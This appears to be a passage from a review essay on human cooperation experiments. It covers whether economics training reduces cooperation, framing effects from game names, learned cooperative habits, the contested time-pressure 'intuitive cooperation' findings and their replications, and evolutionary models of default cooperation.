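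A change in expectations alone can lower cooperation among conditional cooperators. With the payoffs that Frank and colleagues used, consider a student who would pay $2 to avoid exploiting a cooperative partner. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth $2 to her and defecting is worth $1 ($3 minus the $2 of discomfort). If her partner defects, she gets nothing by cooperating and $1 by defecting. Cooperating therefore leaves her $1 better off with a cooperator and $1 worse off with a defector, so she should cooperate only if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

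If a course lowers a student's estimate of the chance that her partner will cooperate from 60% to 40%, she will switch to defecting, although she cares about others as much as before and reasons no better. Her new estimate may be right. In Frank and colleagues' experiment, cooperation was about 61% among other students and 40% among economics majors, so she should cooperate with a typical student from another department and defect against a typical one from her own. Cooperation in a department could stay low in this way, with each year's students correctly expecting little of it from one another.

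Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2022), in *Economics students*, think that, roughly, people who care less about others are more likely to choose economics, and that the training then changes their beliefs. They surveyed 600 students in Granada, 204 of whom studied economics or business. First-year economics and business students were already less likely than other students to say that it bothered them when others had less money than they did, and the difference was no larger in later years. First-year students in both groups were about equally likely to agree that higher unemployment benefits make people less willing to work, but economics students in later years agreed much more than their peers. The researchers acknowledge that this question may measure acceptance of a textbook account of the labour market, or conservative politics, rather than a belief that people are selfish. Girardi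 and colleagues measured expectations more directly and found no reliable change.

Experiments outside the lecture hall show that such expectations are easy to shift, at least briefly. In *Games as frames*, Ockenfels and Schier (2020) had some people play trust games, where the players' interests conflict, and others play stag hunts, where their interests coincide, without showing anyone the results. In a later, unrelated game, those who had played trust games expected less cooperation from others and behaved accordingly. This fits Amadae's worry about what students take from the standard examples. But it also suggests that the choice of examples can reduce cooperation even when no theory is taught, and a teacher could change the examples.

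Expectations about others can't explain the whole difference. Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they knew their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics course, 58% said they would defect, compared with 34% of students from other subjects. The question was hypothetical and the samples were small, but the difference can't come from pessimism about the partner. Gerlach's third players didn't need to predict anything either. When they saw an offer they considered unfair, 16% of economics students paid to change it, compared with 48% of arts students and 60% of science students. Gerlach attributes this to scepticism too, arguing that people feel less obliged to enforce a norm if they think others ignore it. A simpler explanation is that economics students were less willing to pay for fairness, perhaps even before they enrolled.

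The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that studying game theory makes people less cooperative. A lesson can make people play more selfishly within the hour, and several years of studying business and economics may have a lasting effect on some students, especially young ones. But the studies that best control for selection have conflicting results on whether ordinary courses have any effect. People also clearly don't need to learn the theory to defect, since students outside economics defected in nearly two-fifths of their choices in Frank and colleagues' study.

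## The name of the game and the speed of the choice: cooperation as a habit

Binmore thinks that people bring everyday habits into the laboratory and follow whichever one the game reminds them of. If so, renaming a game should change how people play it. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested this in a 2004 paper. They had 48 American students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for money, and called it either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game.

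Before the experiment, dormitory advisers had picked out students who seemed especially likely to cooperate or to defect. The supposed defectors cooperated about as often as the supposed cooperators. The advisers also expected the game's name to matter far less than it did. Liberman and colleagues got similar results from Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions. People may still have stable characters, since a dormitory reputation probably depends on things that a game for small sums doesn't bring out.

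*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists later experiments on names. Five on the list, including the original, compared a community name with one from business or finance:

| Year and game | People | Business name | Extra cooperation with the community name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | 48 | Wall Street | 34.6 points |
| 2009, public goods game | 93 | Stock Exchange | −0.5 points |
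| 2012, prisoner's dilemma | 448 | Stock Market | 18.5 points |
| 2015, prisoner's dilemma | 52 | Banker | −8.9 points |
| 2020, prisoner's dilemma | 204 | Stock Exchange | 10.7 points |

If every participant counts equally, the average effect is about 14 points, less than half the original. This average is only rough because the games differed. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) even reports higher contributions in a "Wall Street" game than in a "Community" game. Names probably affect cooperation in two-person dilemmas, but much less dependably than the 2004 result suggests.

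People also make such connections without a label. According to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, the associations people form with an unnamed public goods game influence their contributions in much the same way as an explicit name does. The Orma made a similar connection when they recognised "the harambee game".

### Do names change values or expectations?

The word "community" could make people care more about each other, or it could make them expect more cooperation. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues, who ran the 2012 experiment, separated these possibilities with two versions of the game. In one, only one of the two players controlled her own choice. In the other, the players moved in turn, so the second already knew what the first had done. The effect of the name disappeared in both. If the name had made people kinder, it should still have made a difference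 when they had nothing to predict.

Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, found that the name of a dictator game, where the recipient makes no choice, hardly affected giving. In the 2020 leadership experiment, too, the name's effect disappeared once the researchers took players' expectations into account.

A strategic player has good reason to pay attention to a game's name when both players can see it. If the word "community" leads a conditional cooperator to expect more cooperation from her partner, she may switch to cooperating without caring any more about others. Similarly, an economics student who comes to expect less cooperation may switch to defecting. Sensitivity to names can therefore be a sign of game-theoretic reasoning, although it could equally come from habit.

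*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* complicates this explanation with an experiment in Zurich. Its 188 participants played public goods games called "Community", "Wall Street", "Environment" or simply "Game". In a one-shot game, average contributions ranged from 10.5 to 11.9 of 20 points across the four names, and participants expected about the same from each other. Over ten further rounds with changing partners, contributions averaged 11.2 points under the community name and 7.4 under the Wall Street name, though they had started at similar levels. The difference was largest among people who had shown the most concern for others in a separate test.

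The researchers suggest that the community name encouraged these people to act on values they already had. But the experiment used each name in only two sessions, and participants in a session could all influence one another through the changing groups. A few early free riders could have lowered contributions across a whole session, regardless of its name.

### Twenty minutes of practice

If cooperation is partly a habit, experimenters should be able to instill it. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand first had 96 people in a Harvard laboratory play about fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in repeated games with a series of partners. Some sessions rewarded cooperation and others defection.

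In the cooperative sessions, two cooperators got 4 units each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got nothing. The continuation probability was 7/8, so a player could expect seven more rounds on average. A player who betrayed a partner who would never forgive it therefore gained one unit immediately and lost an average of 21 later. In the other sessions, a lone defector got 6 and the continuation probability was only 1/8, so betrayal gained two units and lost an average of less than half a unit later. As the researchers intended, people cooperated far more in the first kind of session (about 71% of choices) than in the second (15%).

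Everyone then played several one-shot games. Participants in the less cooperative sessions had received more money at the start, so a difference in wealth couldn't explain generosity afterwards. The table shows the average share of the available money that people gave:

| | After sessions that rewarded defection | After sessions that rewarded cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 9.5% | 22.7% |
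| Public goods game | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| Returned in the trust game | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game | 35.0% | 38.3% |

Ultimatum offers changed least, perhaps because even a selfish proposer has to offer enough to avoid a refusal. The change in the dictator game is more surprising. The giver has no reason to predict what the other player will do, so such expectations can't explain the change, though they seem to explain most of the effect of a game's name.

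Because the recipients came from the same session, dictators might still have been thinking of the people who had just cheated or helped them. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the experiment online with 237 people and told them that the recipient had taken no part in the earlier games. Participants gave 27.4% after a cooperative start and 16.5% after an uncooperative one.

In another experiment with 122 people, those from cooperative sessions were also more willing to pay to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Field researchers found similar differences between societies, but here the experimenters produced the difference by assigning people to different rules.

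The main experiment had only six sessions, three of each kind, which is a small number when the effect can spread among people in the same session. It also had no group that skipped the first stage, so it can't show whether good experiences made people more generous or bad ones made them less so. The habit may also be short-lived. In earlier experiments cited by Peysakhovich and Rand, players moved from repeated games that could sustain cooperation to games that couldn't, and some cooperation carried over at first but soon faded.

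### Do people cooperate before they think?

A habit should have the most influence on people who don't stop to think. Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had already proposed this in 2012. They argued that people develop a quick inclination to cooperate because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and that those who reflect on a one-shot game realise that selfishness pays better there.

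In one experiment, people in groups of four each had $4 and could contribute to a pot that the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who obeyed the time limits, people who had to hurry gave 15 percentage points more of their money than people who had to wait. Nautilus' *Selfishness Is Learned* presented this line of research to a wide audience as evidence that our intuition is to cooperate.

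However, about half of the hurried participants missed the deadline, and the researchers excluded them. This can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that time pressure influences nobody. A third of people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, and the rest decide slowly and give 55%, so the overall average is 60%. In the hurried group, only the quick people meet the deadline, so the average after exclusions is 70%. Nearly everyone can obey an instruction to wait, so the other group still averages 60%, ten points lower.

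Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, following a plan that Rand had helped to write. This time 66% of the hurried participants missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the others failed to wait:

| | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Extra giving by the hurried group, obedient participants only | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |
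| Extra giving by the hurried group, everyone | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |

The original figure for all participants had a margin of error of about ten points, so even the first experiment hadn't established an effect. The margin in the replication was only about two points.

Rand argues that including people who ignored the instructions hides the effect of deciding quickly. His argument has some merit, because the share of people who decided within ten seconds was only about 27 percentage points higher in the hurried group than in the group told to wait. If quick decisions raised giving by seven points, the groups would differ by just under two points, which the replication can't quite rule out. But many of those who missed the deadline had still hurried. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, people took an average of 11 to 16 seconds under time pressure and 22 to 34 seconds when they had to wait.

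*Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* reports that time pressure increased cooperation only among participants who were new to such experiments and trusted others. When Bouwmeester and colleagues tested both factors, newcomers gave slightly less under time pressure, and how much people trusted others made no reliable difference.

### Combining the experiments

Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The experimenters had tried to make people rely on intuition by putting them under time pressure, tiring them out, giving them a second task, or simply telling them to. Rand found that intuition raised cooperation in games where selfishness always paid best, by about four percentage points among all participants and about six when he excluded those who had disobeyed instructions. He found no such effect in games where cooperating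 could be in a player's own interest. In the time-pressure experiments alone, the effect among all participants was just 1.3 points.

In 2020 Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and colleagues updated this analysis with 82 experiments, including the 21 replications, and 29,315 people. Excluding no participants, they found an average effect of 2.2 points. Nearly all of it came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. That instruction raised cooperation by about 15 points more than time pressure did. Without those six experiments, the effect was one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

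Telling people to use their heart sounds a lot like telling them to be nice, so the six experiments may have measured obedience rather than intuition. It may instead be that only these six got people to rely on intuition, but Rand's theory gave no reason to expect that in advance.

Rand replied with another analysis in 2019, after seeing an early version of this work. He blamed the missing effect on the exclusion of games in which players move in turn, and on experiments in which many participants had misunderstood the task or disobeyed instructions. Kvarven and colleagues added the games back and still found no reliable effect. Effects were also not noticeably larger in experiments with more obedient participants. If the true effect is one point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

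Ten seconds may also be too long to catch a first impulse, especially when people can read the instructions beforehand. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, participants had to read the instructions and make their choice on the same screen under time pressure. They cooperated less than people who had more time. This is evidence against a cooperative first impulse, but people rushing through the rules of a prisoner's dilemma may not have understood what cooperating would achieve.

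### Habits from different places

If daily life shapes people's quick choices, those choices should differ between places. *Cooperation, decision time, and culture* describes public goods games with 1,462 online players, mostly from the United States and India. In the first round, most Americans cooperated, and they decided faster when cooperating than when defecting. Most Indians defected, and they were faster when defecting. Both groups were faster to defect after their neighbours in the game had been uncooperative.

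These results fit the idea of local habits. But the researchers observed how long people took and didn't control it. People may decide quickly when they have a strong preference, so a determined free rider can be just as fast as a habitual cooperator.

In an experiment published in 2015, Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni controlled how quickly participants in India had to choose. Time pressure made no difference to how much newcomers to such games cooperated. People with experience of the games cooperated more than newcomers, but only under time pressure. Capraro and Cococcioni concluded that cooperation is learned, and that experience mainly changes what people do without thinking. But they didn't randomly assign experience, so people who enjoy cooperating may have been more likely to come back for more experiments.

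More recently, *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* examined how quickly players revise a habit in repeated dilemmas. Cooperation was highest at the start of each game with a new partner, and after that people followed the partner's behaviour. Time pressure had no effect when they met a partner again. People seem to have arrived expecting cooperation, but we would also expect a high start from conditional cooperators who reason carefully and hope for a good partner.

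### When cooperation becomes the default

Bear and Rand (2016) used a mathematical model to work out when a cooperative default would evolve. Each agent has one default choice, which it makes without knowing whether it will meet its partner again. It can instead deliberate, which reveals whether they will meet again and lets it choose accordingly. Deliberating reduces the agent's payoff by an amount that varies from one encounter to the next, and each agent inherits a limit on how large a reduction it will accept.

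Suppose that an agent who cooperates loses *c* and gives its partner *b*. In a one-shot encounter, defecting always saves *c*. In a repeated one, two cooperators get *b* − *c* each, but if either defects, retaliation leaves both with nothing. Let *p* be the share of encounters that are repeated.

If other agents cooperate in repeated encounters, an agent that cooperates by default gains *b* − *c* in each of those and loses *c* in each of the rest, compared with one that always defects. If *p* is the share of encounters that are repeated, cooperating is the better default when *p*(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/*b*. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, more than a third of encounters must be repeated. The threshold was only 1 in 18 in the example based on Delton and colleagues' simulation because each repeated game there brought ten rounds of gains. Here, a repeated game counts only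 as much as a single encounter.

An agent that cooperates by default gains from deliberating only when the encounter turns out to be one-shot, in which case it saves *c*. So it should deliberate whenever the cost of doing so is less than (1 − *p*)*c*. If half of all encounters are repeated and *c* is 1, this threshold is 0.5. The threshold falls as repeated encounters become more common.

Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. An agent surrounded by defectors gains nothing by cooperating even in repeated encounters, so defecting without thinking is always an equilibrium too. In Bear and Rand's simulations, evolution produced either agents that always defected or agents that cooperated by default and sometimes defected after deliberating. It never produced agents that defected by default and cooperated after deliberating.

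*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that this last result depends on how the cost of deliberating varies. Suppose cooperation has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and a quarter of encounters are repeated. Deliberating costs 0.1 nine times out of ten, and the rest of the time its cost is too high to be worthwhile. If everyone else defects by default but deliberates when the cost is low, a partner in a repeated encounter cooperates 90% of the time. Deliberating then earns an average of 0.25 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.45, well above the cost of 0.1. Cooperation that depends on deliberation can therefore sustain itself too. Bear and Rand had assumed that all costs within a range were equally likely, which rules out this kind of population.

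Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, modelled agents who could make mistakes when deliberating. The agents then deliberated less, and so cooperated more, in one-shot dilemmas where cooperation gave the partner a larger benefit. Gächter and colleagues' participants also cooperated more when the joint gain was larger, though many explanations fit that result.

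### If hurrying makes little difference

In Bear and Rand's model, preventing deliberation should raise cooperation in one-shot games among people who cooperate by default. An effect of about one point is hard to reconcile with this unless people rarely deliberate in the way the model assumes. That is possible, since many of Duffy and colleagues' participants went back to cooperating with a computer that could never reward them for it, even when they had plenty of time. If people never think to question a habit, an extra ten seconds may not change what they choose.

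The case for habits doesn't depend on quick choices being more generous. Peysakhovich and Rand changed people's generosity by changing which choices had earned more in the previous twenty minutes. Their evidence about intuition is weaker. The 65 people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong gave about 16 percentage points more after cooperative sessions, while the 31 who got all three right showed no reliable change. If that difference holds up in a larger sample, some people work out each new game while others keep doing what worked in the last one.

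Even a large time-pressure effect would have been weak evidence about whether cooperation is innate. In Rand's theory, people acquire quick cooperative responses where cooperation benefits them, and would acquire selfish ones where it doesn't. The formal model doesn't show whether these responses are innate either, because agents that copy successful neighbours can reach the same defaults as agents that inherit them.
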